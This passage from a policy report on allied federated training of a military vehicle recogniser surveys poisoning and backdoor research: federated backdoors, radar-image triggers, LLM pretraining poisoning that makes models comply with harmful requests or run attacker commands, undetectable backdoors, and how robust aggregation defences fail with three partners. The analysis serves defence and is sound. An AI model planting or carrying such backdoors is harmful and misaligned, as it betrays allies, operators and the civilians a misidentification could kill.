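| Who can refuse? | The inspecting country can refuse the request, and the buyer can refuse the product | The United States controls where testing takes place. The user can presumably decline to load a file |

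The blank in the F-35 column would matter if a bad file contributed to a loss, because investigators would need to know whether an Italian or an American officer had approved it. The answer may well be in agreements that the governments have not published.

Tests can be poor even when allies have good access. An older report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found that the main American laboratory lacked the equipment to test mission data fully under realistic stress. The F-35 programme office had also cut funding for flight tests of new mission data files. An ally that accepted American test results at that time would have relied on tests with those gaps.

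DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that a test team with American, British and Australian members stopped testing a new version of the aircraft's own software in February 2024 because of critical defects and poor stability. The team allowed limited testing to resume in October. In the 2025 financial year it filed 17 reports of deficiencies in that version, many of them in functions that had worked in earlier ones. Retraining a recogniser can also break functions that worked before. Although the team could stop the tests, the report does not suggest that Britain or Australia could have stopped the United States from using the software.

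Some F-35 customers have also gained control over what their aircraft's support system sends to the manufacturer. Defense News' *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (2019) described a "data guard" that lets a country review and block outgoing data. Norway, Israel, Britain and Italy already had it. B might want something similar for its updates, but these would be harder to review than maintenance records, because an officer cannot read several million changes to a model's weights and see which secrets they reveal.

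Preparing and testing a file is a large job. Naval Aviation News (2025) described an American file that needed engineers, testers, data analysts and intelligence experts from the Navy and the Air Force, as well as civilian contractors. The testers had to solve technical problems in the laboratory before they could finish. The AUKUS teams, by contrast, retrained models while their drones were flying. A coalition that wants that speed as well as F-35-style testing would have to automate most of the tests and keep the laboratory for larger changes.

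### NATO's AI principles and the certification standard

In its first AI strategy, in 2021, NATO adopted six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off.

Traceability and reliability are the principles most relevant to joint training. Traceability calls for AI that people can understand and review, including its sources and the procedures behind it. Reliability calls for testing a system within well-defined uses throughout its life. But the principles allow each state to do this checking itself, so B could satisfy them by reviewing its own labels without sending anything to A or C.

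To make the principles more concrete, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has members from across the alliance, began work on a certification standard at its first meeting in February 2023 and planned to finish it by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and public bodies show that their AI projects complied with international law and NATO's values, with particular attention to governability, traceability and reliability.

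NATO does not appear to have published it. The revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide system for testing and evaluating AI, which suggests that the alliance did not yet have one. NATO's digital strategy, released in January 2026, promotes wide use of AI "with consideration for" the principles and does not mention the certificate. The board may have finished a version for internal use, but C cannot currently ask A for a publicly defined NATO certificate for a target recogniser. Even if it could, C would learn little about the next version of the recogniser from a certificate for the current one, unless the certificate also covered the retraining procedure.

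Most of the 2026 strategy is only advice to national governments, but it becomes mandatory for any country that joins a shared network set up for a NATO-led operation. The strategy calls for standardised data labelling and metadata on shared data, so NATO could in principle make these a condition of connecting. For the recogniser, the requirement would come rather late, because B's annotators may have done their work at home two years before the operation, when the strategy was still only advice.

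### Why two allies' training labels may not match

A can learn from standard metadata that B's file contains training labels, but not what B meant by them. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, call for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries. In the 2026 digital strategy, for example, the demand for "data labelling" appears beside metadata and access controls, so it probably refers to security markings. But a machine-learning engineer could easily read it as an instruction to standardise the names of vehicles.

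A shared dictionary would fix the simplest mismatches, such as "lorry" and "truck". NATO already keeps a database of agreed terms, and its directive requires standards to use them. But annotators mostly disagree about cases that a short definition doesn't settle. If "troop carrier" means a vehicle used to transport soldiers, B's annotators can reasonably apply it to a requisitioned bus, while C's may think it covers only vehicles built for the purpose. Both have followed the definition, and A's averaging will mix their answers into one model.

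The allies would do better to write a labelling guide with photographs of difficult cases, then give annotators from each country the same test. Suppose A's and B's annotators each label the same 500 pictures, 40 of which show buses, and agree on 475, or 95 per cent. If all 25 disagreements are over pictures of buses, they agree on only 15 of those 40. The allies should therefore compare results for each category, especially those in which a mistake could kill civilians.

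This test costs little, and B can take it without revealing any of its own images. It shows how B's annotators interpret the categories, but not whether they took the same care when labelling the training photographs.

### A record for each contribution

None of these standards specifies what B should send A with an update. The table below is the author's own sketch, not a NATO format, of a record that could accompany each contribution. It combines bound metadata with the risk forms of STANAG 4107 and the test results that an F-35 laboratory would produce. The entries are invented. A "fingerprint" is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.

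| Field | What B might enter | What A or C could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | B's update for round 12, sent on 3 May | Match it to the server's log |
| Approval | Name and post of the officer who released it | Check the signature and know whom to ask |
| Starting model | Version 11 and its fingerprint | Confirm that B started from the right version |
| Contents | One update and its fingerprint | Confirm that the file is complete and unchanged |
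| Training data | 31,200 drone images, January to April, mostly rural, none artificial, with the archive number of the stored set | Take B's word for it, or ask for an inspection |
| Labelling rules | Joint guide, edition 4, except that requisitioned buses count as troop carriers | Object before averaging the update |
| Labelling check | Two annotators agreed on 97% of images overall and 81% of buses | Compare with the shared labelling test |
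| Preparation | A's renaming rules, version 3, with duplicates removed | Look for errors in A's own rules |
| Training settings | Five passes, with software version and settings | Ask B to repeat the training in front of an inspector |
| Tests | Marked 6 of 1,000 test buses as troop carriers, against 4 before training | Repeat the test independently |
| Known weaknesses | No night images and few vehicles in snow | Restrict use or collect more data |
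| Security and permitted use | Confidentiality label, and surveillance only | Enforce access, and refuse the update if the condition is unacceptable |
| Storage | Images and update kept for ten years at B's archive | Ask for them after an incident |
| Corrections | Later errors found, with dates and affected versions | Warn crews and decide whether to retrain |

A could verify the starting model and the fingerprints by itself within seconds, and repeat the bus test in perhaps a few minutes. It would still have to take B's word for the number of images and the care taken over their labels, unless B admitted an inspector or could supply stronger technical evidence about its training.

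The record should also let B write "withheld" instead of leaving a field empty. B may have good reasons to hide where it took its photographs, and C can decide whether to accept the update without that information. If the field were empty, C could not tell whether B was withholding the location or had never checked it.

B's lawyers would probably object most to the field for known weaknesses, since D could use it to show what B knew. They might want a vague entry, such as "performance may vary". A could prevent this by rejecting any update that didn't include a result for every agreed test. C would then at least see that the number of misidentified buses had risen from four to six, and could ask B why before A added the update to the model.

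## Experiments on corrupted training contributions

If B's record shows six misidentified test buses where there used to be four, B's annotators may simply have made mistakes. But an enemy may also have broken into B's archive and changed the labels, or somebody in B's ministry may have wanted the recogniser to fail. A sees the same two extra buses in each case, although B's legal position differs a good deal:

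| What happened in B | Example | B's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Annotators label requisitioned buses as troop carriers | B may have broken no rule, unless it was careless |
| Penetration by an enemy | A hacker changes labels in B's archive | The hacking is not B's conduct, but B may have failed to protect the archive |
| Bad faith | The ministry mislabels the trucks its special forces use, so that no ally can spot them | The corruption is B's own act, and B knew about it |

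Poisoning means corrupting a model through bad training data or a bad update. In data poisoning, someone changes the examples or their labels, and training then runs as usual. In update poisoning, someone changes the update itself, which requires control of B's training computers, not just its photographs. Either method can make a model worse in general or give it a backdoor, which is a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Honest labelling errors can affect training in the same way as data poisoning, because the training program has no information about why a label is wrong.

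### Early experiments with backdoors

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, with 100 simulated participants, ten of them in each round. One corrupt participant tried to make the model label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or cars with racing stripes. It submitted one altered update in a single round. The new model then made the chosen mistake on almost 100 per cent of the test images with that feature, without losing accuracy on other images. The effect weakened in later rounds. The attacker did not need to alter any photographs once the model was in use, because a feature already in them, such as green paint, triggered the mistake.

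The second model predicted the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users. Eight corrupt participants in 80,000 could bring the backdoor to 50 per cent accuracy by altering the updates they sent. Attackers who only poisoned their training data needed 400 participants to reach the same accuracy.

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, also found that altered updates were much more effective than bad data. They used ten participants, one of them corrupt, and small pictures of clothing and shoes. Within a few rounds, the shared model classified a chosen sandal as a sneaker with high confidence, while still classifying other items well. Mislabelled examples alone did not achieve this, even when the corrupt participant had about as many of them as ordinary examples.

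These results are mildly reassuring about careless annotators, except when only one ally has pictures of the mislabelled object. The green-car backdoor faded sooner than one triggered by a striped wall behind the car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that honest training overwrote the fault because green cars were more like the honest participants' images. They had also arranged the data so that only the attacker had pictures with the trigger. B could innocently be in the same position if soldiers requisition buses only in its sector, because neither A nor C would have photographs that could correct B's labels.

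### Why one ally counts for more than one phone

Suppose B's wrong labels push one weight up by 0.10, and training in A and C leaves it alone. B counts for 30 per cent of the average, so the shared weight rises by 0.03. In the Reddit experiment the server averaged 100 participants per round, so the same push from one user would have raised the weight by 0.001. The server would then have picked that user again only once in about 833 rounds, whereas B is back in the next one. Over a long period, B's average weight per round compares with a Reddit user's like this:

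$$\frac{0.30}{1/83{,}293} \approx 25{,}000$$

Even C, with a tenth of the data, counts for about 8,300 times as much as one Reddit user.

Joining every training round also helps an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticised the sandal attack because the fault persisted only if the corrupt participant joined every round. That is a serious drawback for someone who controls one phone among millions, but an ally joins every round anyway.

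The partner with the most data may be the hardest to catch corrupting the model. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) describes a hypothetical group of three in which the corrupt member has more data than the two honest ones and mislabels a single category. State A, with 60 per cent of the images, could do the same. Suppose the tests cover ten categories equally. A's model is right 98 per cent of the time on nine of them and 40 per cent of the time on buses, an average of 92.2 per cent. B's honest model scores 92 per cent on all ten. If C looked only at the averages, it would slightly prefer A's model.

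### Radar images of military vehicles

The closest published test to the recogniser uses MSTAR, a public set of radar images showing ten types of vehicle, including T-72 tanks, BTR-70 troop carriers and a bulldozer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, divided 2,814 training images unevenly among ten participants. The corrupt ones added a small bright pattern to some of their images and gave those images a false label. With plain averaging, the results were:

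| Corrupt participants | Images with the trigger that received the false label | Ordinary images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| 2 of 10 | 95.6% | 88.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 98.6% | 83.5% |

Without an attack, plain averaging classified about 95 per cent of ordinary images correctly. A loss of two points could easily be blamed on a difficult batch of images, but a loss of eleven would be hard to overlook. One corrupt participant may therefore be more dangerous than three, because the backdoor works most of the time and overall accuracy barely falls. Hou and colleagues also tested defences, some of which considerably reduced the backdoor's success rate.

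The researchers put the trigger into image files. An enemy in the field would have to make a real vehicle produce the same pattern on an ally's radar, perhaps by fixing reflectors to it, which is harder. Their model only had to identify a vehicle, whereas software for drone footage has to find the vehicle first. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) reports a successful backdoor in YOLOv7, a program that does both. That experiment used photographs of mushrooms. An outside company did all the training, so the experiment is closer to the case in which C accepts a finished model from A.

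The rule for combining updates also affects how much harm corrupt participants can do. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) tests a drone model that ten participants, two of them corrupt, trained to detect fake satellite navigation signals. Under ordinary averaging, the backdoor raised the researchers' measure of its effect by 0.24. When the server gave more weight to participants that reported higher accuracy, the increase was 0.30, because the corrupt ones exaggerated theirs. The detector was not very accurate to begin with, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures. An alliance that weights partners by accuracy should measure that accuracy itself rather than rely on their reports.

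### A few hundred documents

The best-known result for language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training text that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 of these documents were enough to make the backdoor work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

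Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of corrupted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to corrupt. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

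If A, B and C pooled ten million documents, C's tenth would be one million. If 250 of C's documents were corrupted, that would be one in 4,000. An officer who read 1,000 of C's documents, chosen at random, would have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing at least one corrupted document.

The study has limits that matter here. It pooled all the training data, so it did not test the averaging of separate updates. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes, and producing gibberish is very different from misidentifying a bus. Further training on clean text also weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether one would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

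Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested that last point. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models of three sizes, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1 per cent. A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, at 10.5 per cent even in the largest model. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning.

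That was far more poisoned text than the 250 documents contained. However, the largest model still showed some effect at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents. Allies who build on a model trained on text from the public internet could therefore inherit a fault that none of them introduced, and their own careful training might not remove it.

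*Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) complicates the idea that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant. In its fine-tuning experiments, the hidden behaviour was answering "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding a lot of clean data weakened the effect when there were only 500 poisoned examples, but with 1,500 the effect persisted with as many as 400,000 clean examples.

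In the same experiments, another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never showed the behaviour when it trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples, even after fifty passes through them. It showed the behaviour only when the training data also included some clean examples. If that held for a shared military model, B could train a model on its own corrupted data, test it and honestly report that it had found nothing. The fault would appear only after A had mixed in everyone else's data.

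### Honest partners with the same bad data

Most of these experiments assume that a minority of participants are corrupt. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes instead that everyone is honest but that some have used tainted data from outside. Ten participants fine-tuned the language models Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to answer general-knowledge questions. The backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of everyone's data was tainted, and more than 70 per cent of the time when 2 per cent was.

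The backdoor worked less often when the bad data reached fewer participants. With one participant in ten affected, again with a tenth of its data bad, it worked less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent when four were affected. Averaging therefore protected against a problem confined to one participant, which a single pool of data might not. One ally in three is a proportion between the two tested, so the experiment does not show how much harm B could do alone.

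In the radar test, by contrast, one corrupt participant in ten was enough. The tasks and models were too different for a fair comparison. The corrupt radar participant was also trying to plant a fault, while Zhao and colleagues' participants had bad data by chance.

Several allies could easily introduce the same fault by accident. A, B and C might all hire the same labelling company, or buy artificial images from the same supplier. Their updates would then all contain the same fault, and none would stand out. D could ask why none of the three had checked what it bought, but it would be difficult to single out one state as the source.

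In October, *FedGraph* (2026), another study of federated fine-tuning of language models, still described the effect of backdoors on this method as "underexplored". There is even less evidence on the military version. Lee and colleagues' paper on language models trained by allied nations contains no experiments. It describes four threats: leaks of secrets, disruption, misinformation, and free-riding, in which a partner withholds its data but takes the shared model. They call all four "prompt injection", a term for manipulating the text that users give a finished model. But in their misinformation scenario, the attackers also alter training data and weights, which is poisoning.

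An ally can act in bad faith without sabotage, by free-riding. If B withholds its best images of a new enemy vehicle, the recogniser may miss that vehicle, and there will be no corrupted file to find.

### When the server is the problem

The aggregating state can corrupt a model too. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested a dishonest server that never received the participants' data. The server used their updates to reconstruct examples similar to that data, then planted a backdoor that put advertisements into a language model's answers. The model otherwise answered questions about as well as before.

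Participants could weaken this backdoor by training the finished model a little further on their own clean data. C might do this with a recogniser from A, but the model would risk forgetting some of what it had learned, as happens when a model trains on one partner's images alone. Relying on this method would also be unwise, because the backdoors Hu and colleagues planted survived long training on clean data. How long a backdoor lasts seems to depend heavily on what triggers it and how it was planted.

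### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor, and their proofs rest on different assumptions.

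The first method can hide a backdoor in any model by using digital signatures. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ. This proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures with a realistic amount of computing. The proof does not cover an engineer who can open the model and study its workings.

With the second construction, the engineer may have all the weights and all the training data and still be unable to tell a clean model from a corrupt one. The company uses honest data and the agreed training method, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers used to start training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple types of model, one built on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems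 can't be solved efficiently, involving lattices in the first case and hidden patterns in random networks in the second.

A modern vehicle recogniser is neither of these simple types. The proofs also concern one trainer who produces the whole model, as A would if it handed C a finished recogniser, so they do not show that B could plant such a backdoor through an update that A then averages with two others. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data alone would probably leave detectable traces.

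Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit. If an attacker works only through the labels of the training data, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor, because the defender can learn the rule from similar labelled examples in the same way the model did. But the defender needs as many examples as the attacker used, and after one strike C would have only one, a photograph of a bus. The result does not cover attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

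Whether C can work out what triggers the fault therefore depends on which parts of B's systems the enemy reached. C may be able to do so if the enemy reached only the labels, but cannot count on it if he reached the training computers.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method depends on mathematical regularities in the correct answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect these in the labels of drone photographs.

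### From public datasets to an alliance

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) raise the strongest objection to applying this research to allies in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They criticised other researchers for assuming implausibly powerful attackers, some of whom controlled a quarter of all participants, which would mean 250 million devices for Google's phone keyboard. They also tested poisoning among small groups of institutions and found that bad data was "completely ineffective", even with plain averaging. They thought altered updates were unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

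Some of this applies to armed forces, which presumably protect their training computers better than most people protect their phones. But in an alliance of three, an attacker who penetrates one ministry has compromised a third of the members. A contract that may deter B from acting in bad faith will not deter a hostile intelligence service. *CARVY-FL* (2026) points out that an attacker can take over a legitimate participant and send malicious updates in its name. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested only attacks meant to lower accuracy in general, which an enemy might avoid because the allies would soon notice the drop.

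The percentages in these experiments should not be applied to the recogniser. Most of the federated tests used ten or more participants, while the recogniser has three, A, B and C, with very unequal shares. The researchers also chose the triggers and tested the models on inputs that contained them, so a success rate of 85 per cent does not measure how often a trigger would appear in an operation.

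That last point makes honest error look worse by comparison. Suppose the recogniser processes images of 10,000 civilian buses in a year. If an enemy can get a trigger onto 20 of them and the backdoor works 85 per cent of the time, the model misidentifies 17. If an innocent labelling mistake by B makes the model misidentify 2 per cent of all buses, the total is 200.

A also might not be able to tell from the updates which kind of problem it had. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a detector cannot distinguish corruption meant to lower accuracy from an ordinary system failure. To find out whether B had been careless, infiltrated or dishonest, A would need B's access logs and the instructions B gave its annotators, and B would have to agree to share them.

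## Checking updates and testing the merged model

A may have to decide whether to use B's update long before anyone finds out why it makes the recogniser worse at spotting buses. A can count the good examples that B's data would add, compare B's update with the others, or test the resulting model. Researchers have mostly studied comparison, which is the method most weakened by having only three partners.

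### Counting clean examples

Verma and colleagues propose a simple rule for partners that pool their data. A partner should accept an ally's data if they increase the number of clean examples, meaning examples without errors, after it has removed duplicates:

$$Q_n(1-\nu_n) > Q_o(1-\nu_o)$$

Here $Q_o$ is the number of examples the partner already has, and $\nu_o$ is the share of them that are wrong. $Q_n$ and $\nu_n$ are the same figures for the combined collection.

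Suppose A has 10,000 images with 2 per cent of the labels wrong, and B offers 5,000 with 10 per cent wrong. A starts with 9,800 clean images and would gain 4,500, for a total of 14,300. A should therefore accept, although the share of wrong labels would rise from 2 to 4.7 per cent. If B's clean images were all copies of ones A already had, the clean total would stay at 9,800 and A should decline.

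The rule comes from a formula in which a model's precision depends only on the number of clean examples. Verma and colleagues point out that the formula holds only when there is little noise. It also treats errors as random. Suppose A's collection includes 300 pictures of buses, and all 500 of B's errors are buses labelled as troop carriers. The clean total is still 14,300, but at least 500 of the 800 bus pictures have the wrong label. Such errors could come from a saboteur or from honest annotators who misunderstood one category.

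Verma and colleagues also suggest setting minimum levels for the quality and value of a partner's data. Quality means closeness to the truth, but since nobody has the whole truth to compare with, their filtering program estimates it partly from how well new data agree with data it has already accepted. B's pictures of a vehicle that A has never seen would do badly on that measure even if they were accurate. Their formula for value measures how far the new data would change the model's decisions, whether for better or worse, so a batch of mislabelled bus pictures could score highly.

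The same program can apply different rules to different labels, which is probably more useful. A could accept B's pictures of tanks and reject its pictures of buses. This works only if A receives the pictures themselves, because A cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of picture in an update.

### Limiting the size of an update

An attacker can outweigh the honest participants by scaling up an update before sending it. The server can counter this by limiting each update's norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If the norm is above the limit, the server shrinks every change by the same factor to bring the norm down to the limit. For example, an update that changes two weights by 0.3 and 0.4 has a norm of 0.5. A limit of 0.25 would cut the changes to 0.15 and 0.2.

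*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested limits on the size of model updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. One attacker per round tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, about 90 per cent of honest updates had a size, or norm, below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. The attack still worked with a limit of 5, although adding a little random noise to the weights helped against it.

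A limit protects a small group less. In a group of 30 with equal weights, an attacker who sends an update at the limit of 3 shifts the average by 0.1. With 30 per cent of the weight, B could shift it by 0.9.

Size limits can also shrink honest updates. In the worked example of one training round, C's unusual images moved a weight by 0.40, while A's and B's moved it by 0.02 and 0.03 in opposite directions. Limiting C's change to 0.10 would have reduced the rise in the shared weight from 0.043 to 0.013.

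### Taking the middle value

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the partners' values for each weight and uses the middle one. If three partners want to raise a weight by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.2. If the third partner sends 90 instead of 0.9, the mean jumps to 30.1 but the median is still 0.2.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), which provides the theory behind the median, assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution. For the allies, this would mean that they all photograph roughly the same mix of things. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' term for a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.) But allies train together largely because their data differ. If C sent 0.9 because only C had met a new type of vehicle, the median would discard what C had learned about it.

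Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss with 20 honest participants and no attacker. They used handwritten digits and made some digits much rarer than others. When every participant had a similar mix, all the methods scored about 98 per cent. When the mixes differed, plain averaging still scored 98.75 per cent, but the median fell to 80.36 per cent because the model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

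The remedy is to put participants into small random groups, called buckets, average the updates within each bucket and then take the median of the averages. With buckets of two, the median's score recovered to 95.59 per cent. But one bad update spoils its bucket's average. Three partners would make one bucket of two and one of one, so a bad partner would always spoil one of the two averages.

An attacker can exploit the median by copying an honest participant's update, which looks normal. When Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 participants do this, the copied participant's data counted for too much. On uneven data, accuracy was 64 per cent with the median, compared with 93 per cent with plain averaging. In an alliance of three, if B copied A's update, the median would equal A's value for every weight and C's contribution would have no effect. Two partners that had bought the same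 mislabelled images could unintentionally override C's contribution in a similar way.

The allies would also have to decide whether to weight the median by the number of images each ally has. An unweighted median gives C, which has a tenth of the images, as much influence as A. A weighted median would always equal A's value, because A has more than half the images.

Verma and colleagues describe a way to preserve unusual knowledge without averaging it. The coalition keeps several models, and a selector program chooses C's model for inputs that resemble C's training data. This requires a clear boundary around the situations each partner's data cover. Verma and colleagues think such a boundary can be drawn for tables of measurements but not for raw inputs such as drone images.

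### Krum needs at least five partners

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad participant can make a plain average come out at any value it likes, provided it knows what the others are sending. Changing the fixed weights does not help. They proposed a method called Krum, which keeps one whole update and ignores the rest. For $n$ participants, up to $f$ of them bad, it works like this:

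1. For each update, the server finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to them.
3. It uses the update with the lowest total.

Suppose five partners want to change a weight by 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90, and the server allows for one bad partner. Krum compares each value with its two nearest neighbours and adds up the squared differences. The total is lowest for 0.12, at 0.0013, and over 1 for 0.90, so Krum uses 0.12. In practice it compares all the weights at once and discards the other four partners' updates for that round.

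Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires more than $2f + 2$ participants to tolerate $f$ bad ones. Five partners can therefore tolerate one bad partner, and NATO's 32 members could tolerate 14, but three partners cannot tolerate any. If A used the method with three partners anyway and allowed for one bad one, the server would compare each update with $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$ others. Every total would be zero, and their tie-break would select whichever partner came first on the list.

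*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly altered Krum that can run with three partners. It scores each update by its distance from the closest other update, so the two partners whose updates are most alike always tie, and the server uses one of their updates.

Many engineers prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so wastes less work. It had no theoretical guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

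A partner's absence can also leave too few participants for Krum, as happens when one of five allies loses its satellite link. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) deals with absences by reusing the last contribution the server received from each missing participant, so that bad contributions never become a majority just because other participants are offline.

### Errors that no method can remove

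Better methods can only help up to a point. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, compare the error in the combined update with how much the honest updates differ among themselves. The error is the distance from the honest partners' average, and they square both quantities. For any method that can withstand $\hat{f}$ bad partners when $f$ are actually bad, the guaranteed ratio $\kappa$ can be no lower than:

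$$\kappa \ge \frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

For three partners with one bad, the limit is 1. The earlier values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 illustrate this. If C, which sent 0.9, is the bad partner, the honest average is 0.15 and the median of 0.2 is off by 0.05. If the partner that sent 0.1 is bad instead, the honest average is 0.55 and the same median is off by 0.35. In both cases the error equals the distance between each honest partner's value and the honest average. The server receives the same three numbers either way, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

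| Partners | Bad partners the method allows for | Bad partners in fact | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 14 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 14 | 14 | 3.5 |

Three honest partners lose some accuracy by guarding against a bad one, and they lose much more than 32 honest partners would. Allowing for too few bad partners is worse, because the error can then be arbitrarily large, as Chen and colleagues show.

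Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, set a similar limit for the trained model as a whole. Training can succeed only if the first condition below holds, and the model's shortfall $\varepsilon$, compared with the best model for the honest partners, is then at least the amount on the right:

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,[\,n-(2+B^2)f\,]}$$

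$G$ measures how much the updates computed from the honest partners' data still differ when the model is as good as it can be for all of them. $B$ measures how quickly this difference grows as the model gets further from that point, and $\mu$ depends on the shape of the problem. When the partners' data are similar, a method can tolerate up to half the participants being bad, but this share falls as $B$ rises. Tolerating one bad partner in three requires $B^2$ to be below 1. With one bad partner and $B^2 = 0.5$, the term in square brackets is 0.5 for a group of three and 29.5 for a group of 32, so the minimum error is nearly 60 times as large in the smaller group.

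These are worst cases, and the proof concerns simpler mathematical problems than training a neural network. Karimireddy and colleagues also found that their own version of the limit can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest partner's data at once, because the partners' updates then become more alike as training goes on, and attacks stand out. This may well help when the partners' data differ in landscape or camera. It is less likely to help if B labels requisitioned buses as troop carriers and C labels them as buses, because a model could then fit both sets of labels only by memorising individual pictures.

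### How the defences perform in tests

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used handwritten digits and small colour photographs to test 17 defences against 15 attacks. It found almost no method that was reliably robust when participants' data differed.

One of the best defences was FLTrust, in which the server has a small, clean dataset of its own. In each round, the server trains on this dataset to produce its own update, then gives more weight to other updates that point in a similar direction. It ignores those that point the opposite way and rescales the rest to the size of its own update.

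The table below shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results for backdoors and other attacks meant to cause a particular mistake. The participants had uneven data and made several training passes over it before sending an update, much as A, B and C do.

| Method | Attack success, digits | Attack success, photographs | Ordinary accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.7% | 55.8% | 69.5% |
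| Size limit | 68.3% | 58.3% | 70.1% |
| Median | 49.7% | 59.2% | 74.3% |
| Krum | 45.8% | 10.5% | 55.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 54.6% | 8.2% | 71.9% |
| FLTrust | 13.8% | 45.1% | 71.5% |

Multi-Krum was the best of these at stopping attacks on photographs but let more than half succeed on digits, while FLTrust did the reverse. The allies therefore could not safely choose a defence from published scores and would have to test several on pictures of vehicles. The size limit hardly helped in these tests, although a well-chosen one had worked for Sun and colleagues.

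Many published scores also overstate how well defences work. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 per cent tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is hard to attack even without a defence, and about 40 per cent used simplistic attacks.

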